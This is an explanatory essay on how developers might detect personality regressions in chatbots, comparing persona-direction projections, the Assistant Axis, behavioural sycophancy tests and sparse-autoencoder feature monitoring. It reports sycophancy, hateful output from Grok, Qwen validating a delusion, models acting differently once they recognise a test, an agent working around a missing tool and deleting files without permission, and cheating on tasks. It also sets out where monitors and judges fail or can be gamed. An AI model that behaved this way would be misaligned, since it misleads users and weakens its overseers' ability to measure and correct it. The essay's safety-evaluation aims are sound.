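Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, gave two causes for the chatbot's hostility. Conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft soon limited the number of turns in a conversation. The post also reported that 71% of testers' ratings of the chatbot's answers were thumbs-up, so approval ratings gave little sign of the problem.

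On 8 July 2025 Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update the night before had accidentally added old instructions to the model's input, where they stayed for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments to find the responsible lines and blamed three, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to echo hateful posts from earlier in the same thread. xAI tested the cause more directly than OpenAI reported doing for GPT-4o.

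xAI also called the fault "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). That may be true of what changed, but the weights still affect how a model responds to an instruction. None of the three lines mentions Hitler, so the references to him must have come from posts on X, from the model's training, or from both. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative reported. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, likewise thought training had probably contributed. She also pointed to an earlier prompt change, over the 4 July weekend, that told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

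### Scoring the whole system

Suppose xAI had scored Grok on a hostility direction before and after the July update, using neutral prompts without the new instructions. If the weights were the same, each prompt would have produced the same activations both times, so the drift would have been zero for any direction at any layer. Scores from sampled replies might have differed slightly by chance.

To detect the change, xAI would have had to score the model on the full input that it received in use:

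drift = average over threads of [a(new instructions, thread) · u − a(old instructions, thread) · u]

Here a is the activation of the same model in both terms, and u is the hostility direction. The threads matter because one instruction told Grok to match the tone of other people's posts. In an invented example, the average projections might be:

| | Polite thread | Hostile thread |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions | 1.0 | 1.4 |
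| New instructions | 1.1 | 3.0 |

The drift is 0.1 in polite threads and 1.6 in hostile ones, so the two kinds of thread need separate averages.

Instructions can raise a projection without changing the reply, so the developer should also have the model read both sets of replies with no instructions present. The test has to use the exact text the live system sends. A test of the prompt xAI meant to use would have missed lines that a code update added by accident.

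A test of Bing that used single questions could have missed the problem, even with the right prompt. When Roose asked the chatbot to help him buy a rake, it gave him sensible advice before returning to its declarations of love. The relevant comparison is therefore between turns of one conversation. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) explains that the model received the user's message, recent conversation history, search results and hidden instructions, so a realistic test would need all four. Microsoft also described having a conversational agent play users in simulated chats and then checking those chats for harmful content. Chats like these could also supply activations, although a direction may stop working properly late in a conversation.

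Comparing weights can still show how easily each checkpoint becomes hostile. A developer could give two checkpoints the same provocative instructions and threads and measure whose projection rises more. If Musk was right about Grok's underlying model, this test might have revealed a weakness that neutral prompts did not.

### When a model refuses to write the examples

All these tests need a hostility direction, which is hard to extract from some models. Zeng and colleagues tried to extract directions for 53 traits from Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. They scored each trait from 0 to 100 without steering, then measured how much strong steering raised the score. They called a trait natural if it started at 70 or above and rose by no more than 10 points, and steerable if it started lower and rose by at least 10 points. They called a trait intractable if it started low and barely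 moved, or if the model did not produce usable examples of it.

| Type of trait | Qwen: natural | Qwen: steerable | Qwen: intractable | gpt-oss: natural | gpt-oss: steerable | gpt-oss: intractable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical conversation (17) | 6 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| General character and style (19) | 3 | 16 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Teaching children (8) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Working as an agent (9) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

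Qwen could be steered towards "evil", but the same method failed on gpt-oss. When the system prompt asked gpt-oss to be evil, it refused to write the examples, so there was no "evil" average to subtract from. The direction was instead taken from a fine-tuned variant of the model that did write them. Steering the original model with this direction often made its answers more evil, though its written reasoning sometimes flagged that it was heading towards harmful content, and the model then changed course.

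A hostility monitor may be hardest to build for the best-behaved models, because the training that makes them refuse also removes the examples the monitor needs. The evidence is limited to two models, which also differ in size and developer. Milder traits such as impoliteness, sarcasm and sycophancy remained steerable in gpt-oss, and steering raised its sycophancy score by 33 points on average. A monitor for insults like Bing's might therefore be easy to build, but refusals could make it harder to build one for praise of Hitler like Grok's.

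If the model refuses to write hostile examples, the developer usually has checkpoints from before safety training that may be willing to write them. It could also have the model read hostile and polite texts written by others, but a direction built from those texts might respond to hostility in a user's message as well as in the model's own reply. It is also uncertain what the borrowed "evil" direction responds to. Zeng and colleagues showed that it could steer the original model, but they did not test whether projections onto it rose as the model became more hostile. They also had no random directions for comparison, and they used gpt-oss itself to judge the answers of both models.

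Natural traits are hard to monitor for a different reason. Empathy and trustworthiness were natural in both models, and losing either would be a personality regression. But a trait that already scores near the top has little room to rise, so the usual steering check can't confirm its direction. A developer would need to check that steering against the direction lowers the trait's score.

### The limits of a longer list

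A direction measures only the trait someone chose for it. A developer who doesn't think to test for a trait probably won't extract a direction for it either. Zeng and colleagues' list includes a "boundary-violating / over-intimate" trait that fits Bing's conversation with Roose well, but they compiled the list three years after that conversation.

A longer list of traits covers more failures but also produces more false alarms. With 53 independent scores instead of five, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from about 23% to 93%. Checking the directions also takes a lot of computing time. Zeng and colleagues' full steering test took about 10 hours on one GPU for each trait, or roughly 500 hours for the whole list on one model.

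### The Assistant Axis

Another approach is to measure how far a model has moved from its usual character, whatever it has become instead. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built a direction for this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. An LLM judge removed responses that did not play the role, and the team averaged the activations of the rest. They also collected 1,200 responses from the model as its ordinary self. The axis is then a difference of averages:

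Assistant Axis = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean over all fully played roles)

A high projection means that the model resembles its default self, and a low one means that it resembles a typical role.

The axis seems to reflect a real feature of these models. Lu and colleagues found that the direction along which the roles varied most was closely aligned with the axis, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models. Consultants and reviewers were at one end of this direction, and ghosts and bards were at the other. The default assistant was only 3% of the range from one end, whereas on the next nine directions of greatest variation it was at least 27% from either end.

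The team then had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The projection stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing. It moved much further from that end when users discussed emotional problems as if in therapy, or pressed the model about its own nature. The pattern was the same in all three models, whichever model played the user.

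In a regression, the content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. The first result fits Roose's rake question, which briefly brought Bing back to ordinary assistance. It also means that a low projection may partly reflect the subject under discussion.

Low projections moderately predicted harmful replies. Lu and colleagues had a model play each role, answer one unrelated question, and then respond to a request for harmful help. The projection of the first answer correlated with the rate of harmful replies at 0.39 to 0.52, accounting for 15–27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies. Further away, the role mattered more than the distance. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but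 the demon gave more harmful replies.

The axis also affects behaviour. In Qwen and Llama, the team kept the projection onto the axis from falling below a set level. This cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned a malicious role, without lowering scores on tests of ability.

Bing's outbursts would probably have registered on such an axis, because they were both petty and romantic, and those traits were among the least similar to Gemma's default assistant. But Lu and colleagues' conversations ended at 15 turns, about the length at which Microsoft's problems with Bing began. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested behaviour in much longer coding sessions and found that some of its 23 leading models drifted substantially from their assistant manner, even though coding had kept Lu and colleagues' models close to theirs. The longer sessions could explain the difference, or the behavioural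 test may have detected changes that the axis does not measure.

### Whether flattery would register

If an assistant becomes a little too agreeable, its projection might stay the same or even rise. Llama's default character was most similar to traits such as "supportive", "diplomatic" and "generous". When Lu and colleagues steered base models towards the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful.

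*No Matter Who You Are* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were significantly more sycophantic than their base versions, so some sycophancy may come with the assistant role. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) found more mixed evidence. On a direction that separates the user's role from the assistant's, "accommodating" was among the traits closest to the assistant, but "deferential" leaned towards the user. The similarities were modest, and this direction differs from Lu and colleagues' axis.

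Steering experiments suggest some connection between the Assistant Axis and sycophancy. When Kelkar and colleagues steered Qwen along the axis, its preference for the answer that matched the user's opinion fell by 2.41 on their logarithmic scale, somewhat more than with their purpose-built sycophancy vector. But the effects of random vectors on Qwen varied so much that this drop was only about 1.8 standard deviations beyond their average. The effect on Gemma was much smaller. The paper does not make clear which end of the axis they steered towards, so a developer can't infer from it whether a more sycophantic model would score higher or lower on the axis.

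More dramatic sycophancy did coincide with low projections. In one of Lu and colleagues' test conversations, a simulated user became convinced that they were awakening a conscious AI and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality", and called the user a pioneer. Qwen's projection had fallen as the user pushed back, and it stayed low. When the team replayed the same user messages and kept the projection from falling below a set level, Qwen answered more cautiously. The subject of the conversation may explain part of the low projection, but the replay suggests that the projection also contributed to Qwen's replies.

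GPT-4o's replies included both kinds of sycophancy. Its encouragement of the user who had stopped taking medication resembles the Qwen conversation and might have lowered the projection. Calling a bad business plan "genius" could have passed for the work of an enthusiastic consultant. Lu and colleagues proposed tracking how training moves a model along the axis but left this for future work. Kumar and colleagues later compared OLMo checkpoints, but their comparison did not include an update that increased flattery.

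A developer who tried it would have to keep using the axis from the older checkpoint, because the axis is built from the model's default behaviour. If an update made flattery the default, the most flattering replies could score as the most typical of the assistant on an axis extracted from the new checkpoint.

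## What behavioural tests catch that projections miss, and the reverse

A behavioural test scores what a model writes, so it doesn't depend on having a good persona direction. When Kumar and colleagues' fine-tuned model became far more willing to challenge people, its sycophancy projection hardly moved, but anyone reading its replies could have seen the change. However, behavioural tests cover only the situations their designers included, and most rely on a language model to judge the replies.

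### Testing for sycophancy from replies

The common tests differ mainly in what the user does.

| Test | What the tester does | What counts as sycophancy | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | Disputes a correct answer | The model switches to a wrong one | Flattery, or a grovelling tone around a right answer |
| Stated opinion | Asks the same question with and without the user's view | The answer moves towards the user's view | Praise and validation |
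| Feedback on work | Submits the same essay or plan as the user's own and as a stranger's | The user's version gets a kinder review | Excessive praise for both versions |
| Social validation | Describes a personal conflict in which the user is partly at fault | The model endorses the user's side without question | The difference between sycophancy and ordinary sympathy |
| Automated audit | Has another model play the user over many turns | A judge finds sycophancy in the conversation | Whatever the auditing model doesn't try |

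The feedback test can miss flattery that a model gives to everyone. Suppose a model rates a business plan 8 out of 10 when the user wrote it and 6 when a stranger did. The 2-point gap suggests sycophancy. A later checkpoint that rates the plan 9 in both cases would show no gap, although it has become more flattering. GPT-4o's enthusiasm for bad plans may not have depended on who wrote them, so a developer should also compare each rating across checkpoints.

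Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes five sets of prompts used to test for sycophancy. A language model generated four of them, and staff wrote a smaller fifth set about users with severe mental illness or delusions. The prompts target failures Anthropic had seen before, such as praising terrible business ideas, welcoming the idea that we all live in the Matrix, and inventing errors in correct code because the user asked for a fix. Sonnet 4.5 gave significantly fewer sycophantic replies than earlier Claude models on both the generated and the handwritten prompts. These sets would have covered much of what went wrong with the GPT-4o update, but Anthropic published them five months after it.

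Each of the five sets tests a single reply. For longer conversations, Anthropic used an automated auditor, a model that plays the user and can rewind the conversation to try a different approach. It scored general sycophancy and encouragement of delusions, and Sonnet 4.5 improved sharply on both.

The auditor also found a problem that would have looked like progress on a sycophancy score. When a simulated user claimed that 10% of Americans were deficient in vitamin D, Sonnet 4.5 put the figure at 25–40%. When the user claimed 70% in another branch of the conversation, it said 5–25%. The model's answer still depended on the user's claim, but now it moved away from the claim. Similarly, in its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported a marked improvement in sycophancy but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses.

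Rare behaviour is harder to find with behavioural tests. If a model encourages a delusion in one of every 1,000 relevant conversations, a test with 500 of them has a 61% chance of finding no examples, yet ChatGPT's users would still encounter many. A projection might warn of the behaviour before it becomes common by revealing a slight shift in every conversation, but only if the shift and the behaviour have the same cause.

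### Warmer models that pass the usual benchmarks

A model can become less reliable without doing worse on the benchmarks developers usually check. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 1,617 real chatbot conversations and had each of the 3,667 replies rewritten to sound warmer without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models on the new replies: Llama 8B and 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 32B and a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, eight months before the update OpenAI withdrew.

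The team tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models gave wrong answers 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate on every task.

| Questions | Rise in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
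| Conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.2 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

Warm models made more errors than the originals, and emotional messages widened the gap. In the same analysis, it was 6.8 percentage points on plain questions and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. When the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap was 11 points. Ibrahim and colleagues treat this as sycophancy, but the warm models also made more errors when nobody suggested a wrong answer, so only about 4 of the 11 points seem to come from the user's belief.

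The headline figures are higher than these averages, which are a better guide to what a developer should expect. The paper's abstract reports a rise in errors of 10 to 30 points. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), announcing the version published in *Nature*, wrote that warmer chatbots were up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate false beliefs.

Standard benchmarks showed almost none of this. Scores on MMLU (broad knowledge) and GSM8K (mathematics) barely changed, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A developer who checked only ability and safety, much as OpenAI did before the April update, could have released any of the larger models without noticing a problem.

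Warmth itself seems to cause the rise in errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies, the change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Asking for warmth in the system prompt instead of training for it also increased errors, though less consistently. Warm replies were shorter, but errors still rose by an average of 7 points after the team controlled for length.

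The study measured only text. Four of the five models have open weights, so researchers could repeat the training and score the checkpoints on warmth and sycophancy directions. This would be a useful test because the rewritten replies were supposed to keep their original content. The sycophancy projection would be a poor guide to the errors if it rose only as much as the replies' warmth, but much more convincing if it rose most in the models that agreed with the most false beliefs.

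### Errors by the judge

If a judge makes the same kinds of mistake on two checkpoints, the comparison between them is usually still informative. The measured rate of sycophancy is

measured rate = true rate × share of sycophantic replies caught + (1 − true rate) × share of other replies wrongly flagged

In the invented example below, sycophancy doubles between two checkpoints.

| | True rate | Sycophantic replies caught | Other replies flagged | Measured rate |
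|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint | 10% | 80% | 10% | 17% |
| New checkpoint, equally obvious flattery | 20% | 80% | 10% | 24% |
| New checkpoint, subtler flattery | 20% | 50% | 10% | 18% |

In the second row, the judge understates the rise but still detects it. In the third, the new checkpoint flatters people in a way the judge recognises less often, so the measured rise almost disappears. An update that changes a model's style can also change the judge's accuracy, so a developer needs to check the judge against human ratings on replies from both checkpoints.

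Adding a second model as a judge may not help much, because two models that agree with each other could both be wrong in the same way. In *Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025), people and two language models rated invented character profiles for qualities such as clarity and realism. Overall agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), was 0.55 between the people and a GPT model but 0.87 between the GPT and Claude models. Kappa can be misleadingly low when most ratings are similar, as they were here, but the average gap between ratings showed the same pattern, at 0.47 points out of 5 between the people and GPT and 0.24 between the two models. However, these were ratings of character profiles, not of sycophancy.

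A behavioural test may be more likely to miss sycophancy when the judge and the tested model come from the same developer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports results from about 2,400 audit conversations per model, which a version of Claude Opus 4.5 both conducted and scored. If both models treat the same kind of reassurance as appropriate, the audit won't flag it.

### Sounding forgiving and acting forgiving

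Steering checks usually rely on a judge to rate the trait. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) compared the judge's ratings with the model's decisions in economic games. They extracted directions for altruism and forgiveness from Qwen 2.5-7B, using a pipeline similar to that of Chen and colleagues. GPT-4.1-mini selected the example responses for the directions and later rated the steered replies.

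Steering for altruism mostly had the expected effect. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with a steering coefficient of 3. But the judge's ratings did not always reflect the size of the change in behaviour. In a game about compensating someone for a past loss, raising the coefficient from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism rating but increased the amount offered by only half. Strong steering away from altruism even increased the offers in two games.

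Steering towards forgiveness produced a clearer conflict. It raised the judge's ratings in every game but made the model's choices less forgiving in three kinds of game. One was a trust game in which the other player had already betrayed the model. The model could send money, which would triple in value, and the other player would decide how much to return. Without steering, the model tended to sympathise with the other player's difficulties and focus on the possible gains from investing. With strong steering, it wrote about "rebuilding confidence", which the judge rated as highly forgiving language, but sent a cautious sum of around $30.

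The projection would not have shown whether the model had become more forgiving, because steering along a direction raises the projection at that layer almost by construction. Both the projection and the judge's ratings would have indicated a more forgiving model, while the model's choices suggested the opposite. The match between the two measures would be weak evidence, because the same judge had selected the examples that defined the direction. Sun and Zhang acknowledge this circularity. Their forgiveness direction may partly represent the language of reconciliation.

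A sycophancy direction could have the same fault. If steering against it makes a model write "I have to be honest with you" before endorsing a bad plan, a judge might still record an improvement. A developer can guard against this by asking the model for a decision as well as prose, such as a grade for the user's essay, a sum to invest in the business, or the number of cups of coffee the café must sell. The developer can then compare the answer with the right one, or with the answer the model gives when the user has no stake in it.

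Sun and Zhang studied one small model and steered it instead of training it, so it is unclear how often training causes this kind of mismatch between a model's words and its choices. Tests that record only choices also miss some behaviour, such as the profuse apologies that Genadi and colleagues' steered model added to a correct answer.

### Models that recognise a test

Even with an accurate judge, a behavioural test measures only how a model behaves during the test. Many test prompts look artificial, and a model that recognises them may behave better than it otherwise would. Sonnet 4.5's outputs often included remarks that it was being tested, and these became more common as training went on. When Anthropic subtracted directions related to test awareness from its activations, the model cooperated with misuse more often in some scenarios. Its measured misbehaviour was still no worse than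 that of Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.

The evidence on sycophancy is more reassuring. In a similar experiment on Opus 4.6, sycophancy scores stayed near zero whichever direction Anthropic subtracted, and random directions gave similar results. But the experiment could not rule out an effect. In a separate blackmail scenario, the same kind of steering reduced, but did not eliminate, the model's unspoken awareness that it was being tested.

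Newer models recognise tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for the share of audit conversations in which awareness of a test appeared to shape the model's behaviour. The share was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

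When a model recognises a prompt as a test, its activations can change along with its reply, so a projection-based sycophancy score from that prompt may be as unrepresentative as the reply. Prompts from real users are a better remedy than projections, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a sycophancy test on user-provided prompts. Internal measurements are more helpful for detecting that the model has recognised a test, particularly when its output doesn't mention it.

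### How Anthropic combined the two

Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 system card describes how the company compared checkpoints without starting from a list of traits. The team trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction. They checked that it worked about equally well on other checkpoints. Then they ran an early post-training checkpoint and the final model on the same sets of prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased.

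Several features related to factual explanation rose on the handwritten sycophancy prompts, which fits the fall in sycophantic replies. Anthropic suggests that the model had learned to explain facts where it would once have agreed. But the feature with the second-largest increase had the label "Helpful, accommodating assistant responses". Someone watching only that feature might have concluded that the model was becoming more sycophantic. A language model wrote most of the labels, so this one may be inaccurate. The features hardly changed on ordinary documents, which makes it less likely that training had just shifted the model's internal coordinates.

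Anthropic repeated the exercise for Opus 4.6. On sycophancy tests, features for scepticism about supernatural claims became more active during training, again in line with the low sycophancy scores. A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content also became more active across many kinds of test, but in the behavioural audits Opus 4.6 made fewer spiritual remarks than Opus 4.5. These results don't contradict each other, because the two comparisons have different baselines, but the feature alone would have misled readers about the finished model.

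For Sonnet 4.5, the team also used a method that exaggerates the difference between two checkpoints. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the method combines the scores from both checkpoints:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

Suppose the next word must be either "brilliant" or "risky", and the old checkpoint picks "brilliant" 1% of the time while the new one picks it 3% of the time. With α = 1, the amplified model picks it 8.7% of the time. Amplification makes a change too small to notice in a few hundred replies easier to see, and the developer can read the results as ordinary text. When Anthropic amplified the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the replies became blunter. Some replies to a user's mistake included "Let me offer a reality check here". If an update made a model more flattering, the same method would presumably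 exaggerate the flattery. The method needs the token scores of both checkpoints but no persona direction.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes monitoring during training. The team chose features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress, regularly sampled conversations from reinforcement learning, and flagged any in which a feature's peak activation was above the 99th percentile of a reference set. This threshold flags about 1% of ordinary conversations for each feature, and these false alarms add up across features. Anthropic therefore had Claude group the flagged conversations and discard cases such as a model merely reading about deception. Staff then reviewed the most worrying groups.

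One flagged conversation shows what monitoring a model's features can add to a behavioural test. The model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. This solved the task, so a test of the outcome would have passed it. But a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model planned the workaround. Anthropic worried that rewarding the model for ignoring what it represented as a restriction could encourage worse behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring revealed, but never used the features directly as a training signal. Doing so could have made the monitoring less reliable.

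The team also used persona vectors to study why early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering towards "perfectionist", "cautious" or "analytical" made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. Without steering, projections onto these directions were lower before destructive actions than before harmless ones in similar conversations. Positive emotions such as "peaceful" showed the opposite pattern, so a developer looking for anger as the warning sign would have monitored the wrong direction.

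These directions were less useful for explaining what training had changed. Projections related to rigour were higher in the trained model than in the base model. Destructive actions became slightly less common, as one would expect, but cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour increased. Anthropic could not tie these changes to particular features, partly because a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training. In some cases a simpler method worked better. The team searched the training data for phrases and commands from the unwanted behaviour and found examples that had reinforced it.

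None of these measurements appears to have decided a release. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public largely because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Its accounts of the release decisions for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 deal mainly with tests of dangerous capabilities. It is unclear whether a trait direction has influenced any later release.

### Choosing between the methods

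Behavioural results are easier to present at a release meeting than projections. A reply that calls a terrible plan "genius" needs little explanation, but people need scores from earlier updates to interpret a drift of 0.3 standard deviations. A third method, comparing many internal features, can reveal a change that nobody thought to test for.

| | Behavioural tests | Persona directions | Comparison of many internal features |
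|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Ability to send prompts and read replies | Weights of the checkpoints, or of one reader model for scoring text | Weights of both checkpoints and a trained autoencoder |
| Cost | Writing and judging replies; high for long audits | Low per checkpoint once the direction exists; checking the direction costs more | High at the start, then staff time to interpret the features |
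| Coverage of unnamed traits | Poor for fixed prompts, better for open-ended audits | Poor, except for general measures such as the Assistant Axis | Best of the three, if the autoencoder has a suitable feature |
| False alarms | Sympathy or justified agreement that a judge mistakes for sycophancy | Harmless training that moves the projection | Many features change for trivial reasons, such as formatting |
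| Resistance to gaming | Weak if the model recognises the test or training rewards the judge's score | Weak if training or selection uses the score; also affected by recognition of a test | Probably similar, though Anthropic avoided training on the features |
| Ease of explaining a result | High, because people can read the replies | Low without past updates for comparison | Moderate, because the labels are readable but may be wrong |

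## Would a sycophancy direction have flagged or explained the GPT-4o update?

OpenAI could have scored the April update on a sycophancy direction before release. It had the weights, and Panickssery and colleagues had published a way to extract such a direction in 2023. For the score to have stopped the release, though, five things would have had to be true:

1. Someone had chosen sycophancy as a trait to measure.
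2. The direction covered praise and emotional validation as well as agreement.
3. The test prompts drew those behaviours out.
4. The drift was larger than the drift from harmless updates.
5. The alarm outweighed the good A/B results.

Even if each condition looks likely, the five may be unlikely to all hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

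### Whether anyone would have looked

OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o before the update, but none of the company's release tests measured it. Since OpenAI had not added a behavioural test for a known concern, it probably would not have added an internal score for it either. If it had acted on the concern, a plain behavioural test might have been enough. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Comparing the updated model's replies to a few hundred such prompts with the previous version's replies could well have exposed the problem.

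According to the same report, OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests but had not finished them. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, agrees that the company should have had these tests and asks what they would have shown. A test that only counted factual agreement could have missed the flattery, and so could a direction built from factual agreement.

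The best argument for using the direction is that it takes little compute. OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions for the April update, each with a slightly different recipe, and narrowed them to a handful using intelligence and safety scores. A projection read at the last token of the prompt needs no generated replies and no judge, so OpenAI could have scored every candidate. A high score could then have prompted a proper sycophancy test while OpenAI still had other candidates to choose from. Nghiem and colleagues recommend this use for their own monitor, which they call a "canary".

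The score would save some effort, but not much. Someone still has to choose the trait and check the direction, and a short behavioural test takes few resources compared with training a candidate. The score would save the most effort if OpenAI wanted to check every candidate many times during training.

### Whether the score would have risen

In open models, the directions for agreement and praise are nearly perpendicular, so a sycophancy direction would have needed examples of both. Validation may be different again. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model at OpenAI that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The internal feature that most strongly steered a model towards this behaviour was one they call "provocative" and associate with words such as "outrage" and "screaming".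 A direction built from examples of flattery might capture little of this feature. OpenAI described the April update as fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, but it has not reported whether this feature was more active in the updated model.

The prompts could also have included too few requests for personal advice if they had been based on OpenAI's priorities at the time. After the rollback, the company wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

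The A/B test offered a better source of data, because it gave OpenAI real conversations with both the new model and its predecessor, including memory and personal details. If OpenAI assigned users to the two models at random, both groups would have started out asking about similar things, so it could have compared projections on each user's first message in the test. Later messages would be less comparable, because they depend on the model's earlier replies and because people who liked the new model came back more often.

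Even a clear rise in the sycophancy score would have needed comparison with other updates, because a large harmless update could look like a small harmful one. In two of the four models that Nghiem and colleagues studied, training on harmless maths data shifted the trait scores in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but by a smaller amount.

OpenAI had few releases to compare. It counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If the April update was one of them, there were only four others, and an update no different from those would still have the largest drift one time in five. At least one of the four, GG, was also too sycophantic, according to Sam Altman. Unreleased candidates would have made a larger comparison group, but if most of them were trained on the same user feedback, they might have drifted together, and the one OpenAI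 released might not have stood out.

### How many alarms would be real

An alarm is more persuasive if most alarms are correct, which depends on both the monitor's error rates and how common regressions are. Suppose a company tests 200 updates, of which 10 are real regressions. The table uses the error rates of Nghiem and colleagues' seven-trait monitor and of the single "evil" direction they compared it with. These rates are only illustrative because they describe emergent misalignment in small open models, not sycophancy in GPT-4o.

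| | One "evil" direction | Seven trait directions |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| False positive rate | 25.5% | 2.0% |
| Real regressions flagged | 10 × 0.963 = 9.6 | 10 × 0.982 = 9.8 |
| Harmless updates flagged | 190 × 0.255 = 48.5 | 190 × 0.020 = 3.8 |
| Total alarms | About 58 | About 14 |
| Share of alarms that are real | About 17% | About 72% |

Both monitors catch nearly every regression, but with the first, staff would investigate five harmless updates for every bad one. After a few months, they might well stop taking the alarms seriously. If only 2 of the 200 updates were real regressions, the share of alarms that were real would fall to about 4% for the first monitor and 33% for the second.

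The better monitor's false positive rate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 4.4%. In the original example, the share of alarms that are real would be 93% at the low end of that interval and 54% at the high end.

A false alarm matters less if it only triggers another test. Suppose a behavioural test catches 80% of regressions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless updates. If the company ran this test on all 200 updates, it would flag 8 real regressions and 9.5 harmless updates. If the company ran it only after an alarm from the "evil" direction, it would flag 7.7 real regressions and 2.4 harmless updates. Even a poor monitor can help as a first filter, as long as the monitor and the test aren't wrong about the same updates.

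### Whether an alarm would have stopped the release

OpenAI had more evidence than a base rate, because some of its expert testers thought the model felt wrong. Suppose that, given their concerns, the chance of a regression was 30%, or odds of 0.43. An alarm from the weaker monitor multiplies the odds by 0.963/0.255, or about 3.8, which raises the chance to 62%. An alarm from the better one multiplies them by about 49 and raises the chance to 95%. These figures assume that the testers and the monitor err independently. If both were reacting to a warmer tone, the alarm would add less evidence.

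The A/B results should not have lowered those figures much. Users tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model would probably do well in an A/B test too.

Even if OpenAI had believed a warning from a sycophancy direction, it might not have acted on it. Its decision to keep GG suggests that it would accept some sycophancy in return for better abilities. Commercial pressure continued after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that a safer successor was not connecting with users. His message linked to goals that included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

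Since the rollback, however, OpenAI has promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch. An alarm would probably carry more weight under that policy than in April 2025, when the company overruled its own testers. The weakest parts of the case therefore seem to be the choice of trait and the final launch decision. A well-built sycophancy score could plausibly have risen, but OpenAI would have had to choose to measure sycophancy and then block a popular model because of the result.

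### Three levels of explanation

An alarm would not have shown OpenAI what went wrong in training. Nghiem and colleagues say their monitor does not identify the cause of the misalignment it detects. A full explanation of the April update would answer three questions.

| Question | Test | Result that would support a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model move along the direction? | Compare the projections of GG and HH on the same prompts | HH scores clearly higher, by more than harmless updates do |
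| Did that movement produce the behaviour? | Steer HH back by the amount it moved | HH becomes about as sycophantic as GG |
| Did a particular reward or dataset cause the movement? | Retrain without it | Most of the rise disappears |

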